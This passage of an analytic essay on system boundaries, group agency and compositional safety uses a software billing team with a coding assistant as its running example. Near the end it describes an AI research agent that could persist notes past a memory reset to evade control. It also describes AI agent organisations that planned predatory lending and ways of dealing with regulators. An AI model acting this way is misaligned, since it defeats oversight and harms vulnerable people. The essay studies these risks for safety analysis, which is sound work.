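The analyst can ask three questions to test whether a tool or document is part of the system. The first is what the team would lose without it, since Clark and Chalmers point out that removing an outside part lowers a system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. The second, which comes from the adaptation test for agents, is whether the item changes along with the rest of the team. The third, which Hutchins's account of memory suggests, is whether the item carries something forward that shapes later decisions.

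| Item | What the team loses without it | Does it change with the team? | Does it shape later decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets | Its list of work, and the count the company ranks it by | Yes, people write new ones as the work changes | Yes, the engineers and the approver work from them |
| Repository | The code and the history of changes | Yes, whenever an engineer saves something | Yes, each new change builds on what is there |
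| Coding assistant | Speed and most first drafts | Partly, since it fits its drafts to the ticket and the files | Yes, through the code and tests it leaves behind |
| Government tax page | The correct tax rates | No | Yes |
| Electricity | Almost everything | No | No |

Checking whether the system fails without a tool isn't enough by itself to show that the tool is part of the system. Losing electricity would stop the team, but the supply doesn't affect whether the yearly discount applies once or twice. The test can also miss a tool that is part of the system. If an MD-80 crew mislaid the booklet of speed cards, they could find the same figures in the operating manual, so the landing might still go well. But the crew would have lost its backup, and the analyst should count that as a loss.

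The tax page is harder to classify. It shapes the billing team's decisions, but it is part of the surroundings because the government doesn't change the rates in response to the team's plans. The team's own copy of the rate, a line in the repository, is a component because an engineer can correct it or get it wrong. The copy differs from the page much as Otto's notebook differs from the telephone directory. The speed cards fit this distinction even though nobody in the crew can change what is printed on them, because the crew chooses which page to display and that choice is part of the cockpit's memory.

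An analyst who leaves the tax page out of the system should still ask what happens to customers' bills when the rates change. She can set requirements for parts of the system, such as making every ticket about prices include what happens when a customer changes plan mid-year, but she can't require the government to announce new rates on a Monday.

The tickets pass all three tests, which matters for explaining the double discount. A second billing team with the same people, code and assistant would charge its customers correctly if its ticket for the yearly discount included the missing sentence about mid-year changes. Interviewing the staff of both teams before they started work would not have revealed this difference, because it was only in the ticket.

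The assistant is the hardest item to classify. Suppose it keeps no memory from one ticket to the next. It may still seem to remember, because it reads the repository. Its wrong guess about mid-year changes went into both the code and a test. Three months later, an engineer asks for a student discount. The assistant reads the old test, assumes it shows how discounts should work and repeats the guess. The repository has preserved the decision, much as the markers do in the cockpit. But the pilots check their markers against each other and the card before they land, while nobody on the billing team checks an old test against what customers agreed to.

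So the analyst should count the assistant as a component, and examine it together with the files it reads. A trial of the assistant on fresh problems, with an empty repository, wouldn't reveal this route to a wrong bill. (The website team's work may reveal others, since the same assistant is a component of that system too.)

### A person with a notebook

Drawing the boundary this way may produce more systems than anybody wants. One reader who raised this with Trim accepted that he was in some sense one system alone and another with a notebook and pen, but he suspected that the second wasn't worth recognising separately in practice.

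Clark and Chalmers would also describe just one system, but the larger one. In their view, Otto himself is best understood as the man and the notebook together. This description is enough to predict where Otto will walk on an ordinary day, and a separate description of the man without his notebook would only add work.

An analyst looking for ways that things can go wrong has a reason to keep both descriptions. Someone could change an address in Otto's notebook without touching Otto, and because he trusts the notebook, he would go to the wrong street without suspecting anything. Describing the man and the notebook separately lets the analyst see this kind of tampering and think about how to prevent it. The reader doing a sum with pen and paper can probably ignore the distinction if he checks the answer against his own rough estimate, since a slip on the page then won't lead him far wrong.

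The billing engineer is closer to Otto when he uses the assistant. Working alone, he has to decide how the code should handle mid-year changes, so he might notice that the ticket omits them, and he would probably ask a colleague. With the assistant, he gets a finished draft with that decision already made. The engineer alone and the engineer with the assistant can therefore fail differently on the same ticket, so they are worth distinguishing.

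## When a group has goals its members lack

A system's goals need not match the goals of its members, a principle Trim calls preference independence. When a system contains only one person, such as an engineer with a coding assistant, an analyst can at least ask that person what the system's goal is. The whole billing team has five people, and all of them would say they want correct bills, yet the team may be steering towards closed tickets.

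His main example is an employee whose firm is working to replace him. The employee works for the wages, and his work helps the firm reach the point where it no longer needs him. In the billing company, he could be an engineer who writes careful notes on the old pricing code that the assistant can later use to do his job.

"Independence" is a slightly misleading word, because the members' goals influence the system's. If all the engineers lost interest in software and quit, the company would soon stop sending bills. Trim claims only that membership doesn't guarantee that the goals match. Anyone who thinks a system shares its members' goals has to show it, either by finding where the system's preferences are encoded and how it acts on them or, less conclusively, by watching what it does.

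A single mismatch anywhere is enough to prove that much. Three stronger claims are easy to confuse with it:

- **Difference:** a group can have a goal that none of its members has.
- **Irreducibility:** nobody can work out a group's goals from its members' goals.
- **Conflict:** a group can pursue a goal that harms its members' interests.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. If three colleagues want to spend £100, £200 and £600 on a party and agree to spend the average, they will spend £300. Nobody wanted to spend that amount, so the group's goal differs from each member's, but anyone can work it out from what the members wanted. The employee's case clearly involves conflict, but the other two claims may not apply, because the firm's goal may simply be the owner's goal of saving the employee's salary. Conflict can arise even when everyone agrees, as when all the engineers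 want to close tickets quickly and all of them later have to work in the code they neglected.

Trim also describes a dysfunctional romance in which both people would be better off apart, but the relationship seems to prefer that they suffer. This is also conflict, but if each person stays out of fear of being alone, those fears are enough to explain the situation. Before crediting the relationship with a goal, we would need evidence that it adapts, such as a new source of misery reliably appearing whenever the couple deals with an old one.

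### The discursive dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made the best-known argument for something like irreducibility. It starts from a problem with voting that the billing team could face while the approver is on holiday.

The company lets three engineers, Asha, Ben and Carl, decide on a release by majority vote. Its policy is to release a version if the tests pass and a manager has authorised the change, and otherwise to hold it back. The engineers could disagree about whether each condition is met, because one of the tests fails about one time in ten for no clear reason, and somebody made a small edit to the change after the manager authorised it.

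| | Do the tests pass? | Has a manager authorised the change? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer has applied the policy correctly. But a majority thinks each condition holds, and a majority also thinks the team shouldn't release. Together, these majority views contradict the policy, a problem called the discursive dilemma.

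It generalises a puzzle about courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. If the judges vote on the retrial itself, the defendant gets one by two votes to one. If they vote on the two grounds separately, each ground fails by two votes to one and there is no retrial.

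The engineers have the same choice of procedures. If they vote only on whether to release the version, they hold it back, but if they vote on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results, they release it. So two teams whose members have the same opinions can make opposite decisions.

A cleverer voting system wouldn't get rid of the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for turning individual answers to connected questions like these into group answers can meet all four of the following conditions:

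1. It works for any consistent set of answers that the members might give.
2. The group's own answers are complete and consistent.
3. Every member's answers count equally.
4. The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

If the team votes on the conditions, it gives up the fourth requirement. Its decision to release then depends only on what the engineers think about the tests and the authorisation, and no longer on what they think about the release itself.

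List and Pettit conclude that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes form a view on a question that isn't determined by its members' views on that question. They think a group that does this reliably and acts on the results is an agent in its own right. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises List's definition of an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and can interact with its surroundings on that basis. List thinks some firms, courts and states really meet this definition, because social scientists can't otherwise make sense of what they do.

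Suppose the policy in the example has a third condition, that customers have had a week's notice, and each engineer thinks a different one of the three conditions fails. If the team votes on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and the team releases a version that every engineer thinks it should hold back.

The dilemma's support for irreducibility is more limited. An analyst can't predict the release from the engineers' views on whether to release, but can predict it with certainty from the full table and the voting procedure. The dilemma also concerns single decisions, so to show that the team has a lasting goal, the analyst would still have to find out how it responds when circumstances change.

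### The individualist reply

Individualists deny that any of this requires an agent besides the members. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses "the team released the software" as meaning, roughly, that there was a release to which every member, and nobody else, contributed. The only agents in this analysis are people. John Searle accepts that people can have intentions of the form "we will release on Friday", which don't reduce to a set of private intentions plus beliefs about each other, but he locates those intentions in individuals' heads.

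Fourie considers Velasquez's objection to collective agency the strongest sustained one. Velasquez holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, whose intentions it both carries out and shapes. On this view, a person has intrinsic intentionality because beliefs and purposes literally exist in her conscious mind. A corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, either because people find it useful to compare it to a human or because a body such as a court has declared that it will treat the corporation as if it had intentions.

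An individualist can fully account for the unwanted release. Three people agreed to follow a procedure, each answered three questions, somebody counted the votes, and somebody pressed the button. The procedure existed only because people had agreed to it.

That seems right, but the account works only because it includes the procedure. An analyst who asked the engineers only whether they wanted to release would predict no release. If she also asked how they decide, she would predict the release correctly, whether or not she believed in group agents. French, whom Fourie also discusses, argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision-making rules make it an agent. Someone who rejects his conclusion can still agree that the analyst needs to read both.

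*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social science to group minds, found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. The proposed explanation is that people expect more consistency from an individual than from majority voting, so the dilemma bears on how to design institutions and not on whether groups have minds. The result is still relevant to safety analysts, who are mostly interested in the design of the institution.

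Members can also exploit the procedure by voting dishonestly. Ben thinks the tests pass but doesn't want the release to go ahead. If the team votes on the conditions, he can block the release by claiming that the tests fail, because Carl will vote with him. The team then records a judgment about the tests that two of its three members privately reject. Some critics of List and Pettit argue that groups whose members vote this way will form too many false beliefs to be worth describing as agents. Even if the critics are wrong, the analyst can't assume that the recorded votes are the engineers' honest opinions.

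### From many agents to one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They don't address whether groups have minds. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a single agent with abilities and goals that none of them has alone.

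They describe a group with a causal game, a diagram that shows who decides what, which events depend on chance, what each player is trying to maximise, and which of these affect which others. The diagram also shows each player's policy and how it depends on the other policies and on the way the world works. A player is an agent with a certain goal if its policy is a best response whatever the other players do and however the world works. This means that no other policy would do better for that goal on average.

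By this definition alone, a rock is an agent whose goal is to score 5 in all circumstances, because anything it does meets that goal equally well. So Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would differ between at least two situations.

The next step is abstraction, which replaces the detailed diagram with a simpler one in which a single agent stands for several. The modeller needs a dictionary that translates the detailed variables, and changes to them, into the simpler model's terms. She can then make a change in the detailed model, let all the players respond, and translate the result. Or she can translate the change first and let the single agent respond. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same result for every change the dictionary covers.

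Their first example is the two-part learning program that Kenton and colleagues had modelled both as two agents and as one. One part, the actor, picks actions, and the other, the critic, predicts rewards. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither is trying to get a high reward, but the program as a whole seems to be.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. The program can take action 0 or action 1, after which the world is in either a good state, where the program gets a reward with probability 0.9, or a bad state, where the probability is 0.2. Action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.3, and action 1 with probability 0.6. An accurate critic therefore predicts:

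- for action 0, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- for action 1, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The actor picks action 1 because the critic's prediction for it is higher. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same calculation and pick the same action. If the experimenter swaps the two actions' chances of leading to the good state, the critic's predictions swap too, and both models switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree however the experimenter changes the states or rewards. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model without explaining why it was legitimate.

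This matters for safety because an inspector who tested the actor and the critic separately would miss the whole program's incentive to influence the state of the world. A standard test for single agents suggests that neither part has that incentive on its own.

So the program is a clear case of difference but not of irreducibility, because the proof derives the goal of the whole from the goals of the parts and how they are connected.

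### Shared goals and fixed parts

Agents who all want the same thing don't automatically form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with a shared payoff. An example would be two billing engineers who each choose between an old and a new format for storing prices. The payoff is 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently.

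A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format. But if both engineers are using the old one, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, so they may keep using it indefinitely. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the team prefers the old format. The outcome changes if each engineer chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to her choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Both then pick the new format, and the pair does count as a collective agent. The engineers' goals are the same in both cases, so predicting what a group will do also requires knowing how its members reason about each other.

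Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every component behind its decisions has a fixed policy that doesn't respond to changes elsewhere. The result requires the higher-level model to be a valid abstraction of the detailed one, and every change somebody could make in the higher-level model to correspond to a change in the detailed model. The translation between the models must also keep all the information the supposed agent acts on.

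The condition about information is there because a coarse description can make a fixed policy look adaptable. If a program approves every small change and rejects every large one, but the modeller records both kinds only as "changes", the program will seem to get stricter in a month with many large changes.

The result can't rule out that the billing team is an agent, since engineers who learn that the company has stopped counting tickets may change how they work. It is more useful for safeguards made of fixed parts. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using similar results to check that AI programs meant to argue against each other, so that a judge can find the truth, aren't acting as one agent. However, a fixed policy can include reading and following the latest instructions. A group of programs with such policies might not count as an agent in this model but could still change its behaviour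 a great deal when someone sends it a new instruction.

### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to test how well a one-agent model can work for larger groups. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is a × q − b × q² − d × Q², where q is her country's pollution and Q is the world total. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens, so citizens disagree about how much pollution is worth having. The researchers then lowered a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the countries' pollution would change once everyone had responded to everyone else.

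They compared three ways of voting. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their payoffs, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff. In median voting, the country picks the middle preference. In the random dictator system, it picks one citizen at random and does what she wants.

For each system, they trained a neural network to work out each country's goal from the changes to its citizens' preferences, assuming that a country has a payoff of the same form as a citizen's. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The errors are averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries.

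| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% (a larger error) |

Under VCG, each country is exactly an agent by construction, because adding up payoffs of this form gives another payoff of the same form. The remaining error in the VCG figure comes from the network's imperfect estimates. Median voting is the better test because the country model was not guaranteed to fit.

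The random dictator result is also open to interpretation. Once a country has drawn its dictator, it behaves just like an agent with her goals. But the next dictator may have different goals, and no model can predict the draw from the citizens' preferences. So the low score may mean that the country's goal keeps changing, not that it never has one. A billing team in which a different engineer sets the priorities each week could look just as aimless to someone who averaged its behaviour over a year.

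The experiment is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, and it doesn't establish that real countries behave like agents. It does help with irreducibility, because the network's only task was to calculate a country's goal from its citizens' preferences, and it did this well for two of the three systems. An analyst who knows the members' preferences and the rule that combines them may find a group's goal quite easy to work out, even when no single member shares it.

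### When joining benefits every member

A group can have a goal of its own and still be good for everyone in it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) worked out when this is possible in a model designed for the competing tendencies inside a neural network. An agent in the model is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. These probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it favours, and its satisfaction with an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives it.

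The group forms its probabilities by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1. A member gains by joining if it is more satisfied on average under the group's probabilities than under its own. Its gain is the sum, over all outcomes, of (group probability − own probability) × log(own probability).

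If there are only two outcomes, two members who disagree can't both gain. Suppose the team can either release or wait, and Asha gives release a probability of 0.6 while Ben gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the group's probability is about 0.79. Asha gains 0.08 because the group gives release, her favourite outcome, a higher probability than she does. Ben loses 0.25 because the group gives it a lower probability than he does. Changing the weights doesn't help, since the group's probability always falls between theirs and so can't be more favourable to both. If Asha preferred waiting, the compromise would make each of them less likely to get their favourite.

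With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose the team can release after a full review, wait a week, or release at once. Asha and Ben agree on the best option but have different second choices:

| | Release after review | Wait a week | Release at once | Gain for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Ben | 90% | 1% | 9% | |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | +0.04 |
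| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.09 |

Multiplying the members' probabilities gives a low probability to any option that one member nearly rules out, which leaves more for the option they both like. Each member's risk of their worst outcome rises from 1% to about 3%, but the extra chance of their favourite outweighs this.

The simple average leaves both members worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that, however many outcomes there are, averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. They compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random, because unlucky members may get one whose preferences are the opposite of theirs.

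Lee and colleagues show that logarithmic pooling has limits too. Some agents are incompatible, so any choice of weights leaves at least one of them worse off. An agent made up of smaller agents can also gain from joining a group while one of those smaller agents loses. For example, a company could benefit from a partnership that is bad for its billing team, much as Trim's firm benefits from a plan that is bad for the employee.

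These results support difference and conflict, but the pool's goals are again easy to calculate from the members' probabilities and weights. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in the model can be the product of any number of distinct smaller agents, so knowing only the group's goals isn't enough to work out who its members are or what they want.

The model's weak point, at least for a team of people, is that it treats expecting something as favouring it. An engineer who is 90% sure that a release will fail doesn't usually want it to fail. The assumption is more natural for a language model, because training rewards it for giving high probability to the text that comes next. But Lee and colleagues say that even in a language model, their "subagents" need not correspond to anything an inspector could find inside the network.

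### Whether the members have to be human

A group can have a goal that its members lack even if none of them are human. If programs gave the same answers as Asha, Ben and Carl, the team would face the same dilemma, and List and Pettit's proof would still apply. The actor and the critic are already programs, and the citizens of the five countries are formulas.

List (2025) accepts this consequence in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where he argues that whether a system is an intentional agent depends on whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as one. Being made of mindless parts doesn't disqualify it, because humans are made of mindless cells. Velasquez would see a big difference between the two teams, since the human team's members have real intentions and the other team's may have none, but customers would receive the same release from either team.

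Conflict is a partial exception. A group's goal can harm a member's interests only if the member has interests, and people clearly do. An employee whose firm replaces him loses his income, but if the firm replaces one version of the coding assistant with another, it isn't obvious that the old version loses anything. Lee and colleagues can define gains and losses for any set of probabilities, but a negative number in their model doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is harmed.

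Human members may also matter because of how they reason. The two engineers stayed with the old price format because neither expected the other to switch. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that AI agents may deal with copies of themselves or be able to inspect each other's settings. Two copies of one program could each infer that the other will make the same choice, and both would switch to the new format immediately. Replacing the engineers with these programs would then create a collective agent where there hadn't been one, even though the programs had the same goals as the engineers.

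## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The analyst would save a lot of work if she could inspect the billing team's parts one at a time and conclude that the team is safe. She can do this only if composition, the joining of components into a larger system, preserves safety.

People often combine the parts' records by multiplying their error rates. Suppose the assistant's draft contains a pricing mistake one time in 50. The tests miss one mistake in 10, the engineer misses one in 10, and the approver misses one in 5. A wrong price goes live only if the assistant makes a mistake and all three checks miss it. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00004, or one change in 25,000.

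This is correct only if each safeguard's misses are unrelated to the others'. In the double discount they were closely related, because the code and the tests contained the same wrong guess, and the engineer and the approver both trusted the tests. Suppose every mistake were like that, so that the tests caught none, the engineer missed half, and the approver missed nine in ten of those. The chance of a mistake getting through would be 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009, or about one change in 110.

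*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations often do the first calculation, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. The figures for each component also tend to assume good maintenance, which includes people following procedures that seem unnecessary.

The standard calculation also tends to make extra safeguards look good. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, consider a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI program warns operators that leaking gas is about to become flammable. If the designers add a monitor for the program and a check on its input data, the calculated risk falls because the program will miss fewer leaks. But the calculation has no term for operators who lack the training to use the warnings. They propose multiplying the risk by a number between 0 and 2, which is below 1 when the people, technology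 and organisation fit together well. This would prompt an analyst to look at the fit, but she couldn't tell from a single number which interaction to fix.

### Safety as a property of the whole

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a theory of safety that starts from the interactions between a system's parts. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on it, describe safety as an emergent property, one that is simple to describe for the whole system but complicated or impossible to describe part by part. "Customers pay what they agreed to" is a simple description of the billing team working safely. Neither the assistant nor the approver can have this property alone, because the assistant has no information about what customers agreed to and the approver doesn't write the code.

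In Leveson's theory, a system stays safe because controllers keep it within constraints. A controller acts on a process and uses feedback to find out what happened. Accidents can occur even when every part works as intended, for instance because feedback comes too late or two controllers each assume the other is dealing with a problem.

Feedback also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could dangerously fail in the cold, but the organisation never brought that knowledge together.

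A component's good record in one system may be weak evidence that it will be safe in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX airliner had already performed successfully in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody told pilots about. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's scores on safety or alignment tests as evidence that a deployed system is safe. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient. They argue that even when a large model does nearly everything a system does, calling it one component only hides the many parts, inputs and human choices that went into it.

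### Hazard analysis for the billing team

Leveson's method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides it into four stages, and the analyst can apply all four to the billing team.

She begins with the losses, which the company has already chosen: a customer pays a wrong amount, or card details reach an outsider. Then she lists the hazards. Older methods usually look for component failures, but STPA looks for hazardous states of the whole system. One such state is a live version that would charge some customers an amount they didn't agree to. Another is a live version that writes card numbers to a file outsiders can open.

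The team negates each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the live version must never write card numbers to a file outsiders can open". This is easy, but the team must still work out how to enforce it.

The second stage is a map of who controls what. Mylius lists people, teams, computer programs and AI agents as possible controllers, so the analyst can put them all in the same table:

| Controller | What it does | What it controls | Feedback it gets |
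| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company managers | Rank the teams | The engineers' priorities | Number of tickets closed |
| Engineer | Assigns tickets, then accepts, edits or rejects drafts | The coding assistant | Draft code and test results |
| Approver | Releases a version or sends it back | The live billing software | Changes, tickets and test results |
| Live billing software | Charges cards | Customers' payments | Confirmation from the bank |

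As the last column shows, the bank confirms that a payment went through, but nobody receives a comparison of what customers paid with what they had agreed to pay. The approver could release wrong prices for months and receive only confirmations of successful payments.

At the third stage, the analyst takes each control action and looks for four ways it could be unsafe. Suppose the approver can also pause all card charges while engineers repair a fault. Her two actions could go wrong like this:

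| | Releasing a version | Pausing card charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't do it | The double discount stays live because she holds back the version that fixes it | Charging continues after she learns of the double discount |
| She does it, and it causes a hazard | The new version adds tax twice | The pause interrupts a batch, and the software later charges some customers again |
| She does it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A new tax rate goes live the day before it becomes law | The pause begins after the month's charges have gone out |
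| She does it for too long or too short a time | Doesn't apply, since a release happens all at once | Charging restarts before the corrected version is live |

The first row shows that an approver can't make the team safe by sending everything back. Withholding a repair is hazardous, even though a late release isn't a loss in itself.

The analyst lists these actions before considering what would cause them or whether the team already has a safeguard against them. In the fourth stage, she works out scenarios that would lead to each one. The approver might release a version that adds tax twice because she wrongly believes that the tests cover complete invoices. She might leave the faulty version live because nobody tells her what customers are paying. Or she might correctly send it back, but a fault in the release software publishes it anyway. Better training for the approver could help with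 the first scenario but not the other two.

Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Among the unsafe actions he found, the agent could save notes in the company's files and read them after the company resets the agent's memory. Testing the reset alone would miss this, because the reset could work perfectly. Similarly, the billing team's assistant could carry a wrong guess from one ticket to the next through the repository.

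*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. A team may have to work to keep meeting this constraint even when it changes nothing. If the assistant's maker upgrades it so that it can rewrite 40 files for one ticket, the approver's weekly review immediately becomes much weaker.

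Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that workshops and expert discussions might miss. He also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but important defects are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened.

### An overcharge with no broken part

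The billing team can overcharge a customer even if every component meets its specification. Suppose the repository stores prices without tax, and the code for each type of invoice adds 20% tax. Two engineers, Asha and Ben, each take a ticket on Monday.

1. Asha's ticket asks her to store prices with tax included and to remove the tax step from every existing invoice type. She does both, and saves her work on Tuesday.
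2. Ben's ticket asks for a new invoice for customers who change plan mid-year. It tells him to take the stored price and add tax. The assistant drafts exactly that, and Ben saves it on Wednesday.
3. Ben's test supplies its own sample price of £100 and expects an invoice for £120. It passes, both before and after Asha's change.
4. The approver's job is to compare each change with its ticket and its test results. She does so carefully, finds that everything matches and releases the new version.

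A customer then changes to a plan that costs £100 before tax. The repository stores the price as £120, Ben's code adds another 20%, and the customer pays £144.

The assistant, the tests, the engineers and the approver all did what their instructions required, so retraining any of them to follow those instructions more closely would make no difference. The team could add a test that checks a price from the repository through to the finished invoice. Or it could store a label with each price showing whether it includes tax, so that the code can avoid adding tax twice. Kroll and colleagues prefer the second kind of redesign, which removes a hazard instead of relying on someone to catch it.

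A healthcare program in the United States had a similar fault. It used patients' healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were, so that the sickest could get extra care. But Black patients there spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

Nobody could have put the right specification in Ben's ticket by thinking only about his invoice. Adding tax was correct on Monday and wrong on Wednesday because of something Asha did in another file. With a good enough specification for every part, any accident would involve some part breaking its own. But those specifications would have to include how the parts depend on each other, and the analyst can only write them after looking at the whole system.

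### When safety carries over

Safety can carry over from the parts to the whole if the analyst writes these dependencies down. Computer scientists do this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part's promise holds only if the other parts keep theirs. For the tax example, the argument would be:

1. The price store guarantees that every stored price excludes tax.
2. The invoice code guarantees that each customer pays tax exactly once, assuming that every stored price excludes tax.
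3. Therefore, the two together guarantee that each customer pays tax exactly once.

The first line discharges the assumption in the second, meaning it shows the assumption is true. Asha's change removed the first line. If the team had kept a list of assumptions, she could have searched it for anything that relied on prices without tax, and Ben could have added his new invoice to it when he started work. Neither would have needed to reread all the code.

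The reasoning can fail if it is circular. Suppose two people each promise to pay their half of a monthly bill if the other pays. If neither pays, neither has broken a promise, but the bill is unpaid. The usual remedy is to make each promise depend only on earlier payments, so that each person promises to pay this month if the other has paid in all earlier months. No months come before the first, so both must pay then. Both must therefore pay in the second month too, and so on.

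For the whole billing team, the chain of promises might start with the ticket writer, who guarantees that each ticket covers every case. The engineer guarantees correct code, assuming the ticket is complete. The approver guarantees that no wrong price goes live, assuming she sees every price change and has time to read it. The company can make her assumptions true fairly easily. Software can put every price change on one page, and a rule can limit how many changes go into each release.

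Everyone else assumes that the approver will understand what she reads and send back every wrong price, and this assumption is the hard one to prove. Software can prove that she signed, but not that she understood the change or that she would refuse to sign on a busy Friday with a manager waiting at her desk. Her past record provides some evidence of how she will handle the next release, but no guarantee.

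The promises may also become circular without anyone noticing. The engineer checks his code a little less carefully because the approver will look at it later, and she skims it because he has already checked it. Each relies on care that the other would take only if working alone.

Replacing the approver with an AI model would leave the analyst with much the same difficulty. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. He notes that such results concern the worst case, and that some networks may be easy to check.

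A small program that checks a dozen sample invoices and blocks any release that gets them wrong is much easier to verify. It covers only those invoices, far less than the approver is supposed to cover, but the analyst can be sure it will work. Each check like this reduces how much depends on the approver's judgment.

Some assumptions are about things outside the system, so no component can guarantee that they hold. Großmann discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a safety specification, a model of the world and a program that checks proofs. He points out that its guarantees would hold only if the specification and the model were good enough. Likewise, a proof that the billing software always charges the correct tax would hold only if the team's copy of the tax rules were up to date.

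### Organisations made of AI agents

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good behaviour carries over from single AI agents to groups of them. Each group, or "AI organisation", consisted entirely of AI agents, which had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards the same goal. The researchers gave 12 tasks to these organisations and to single agents.

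Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against wrongdoing. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers often include poorer households and members of certain minorities, who frequently extend their loans or pay late fees. The agents in the consultancy worked by email as managers, specialists and interns, and one wrote the final proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and was told to imagine the discussion, so the roles themselves couldn't explain a difference in the results.

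The other two tasks each went to a team of software agents, organized much like the billing team but without people. A project manager agent divided the work into tickets, and coding agents wrote code in a shared store and approved each other's changes. One team had to recommend 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Both tasks required a trade-off between the business goal and the ethical one.

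Seven AI models from several companies graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The software tasks needed no graders because the researchers could count the views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases.

The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1. On the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations. Single agents refused the job more often, and refusals got almost full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also found the organisations' work less ethical, although only one person rated each one.

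The difference could be large, as in the lending task. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a summary of the experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent called the request predatory lending and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation planned to find customers in low-income areas and keep offering them refinancing, and added a plan for dealing with regulators.

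### How the organisations went wrong

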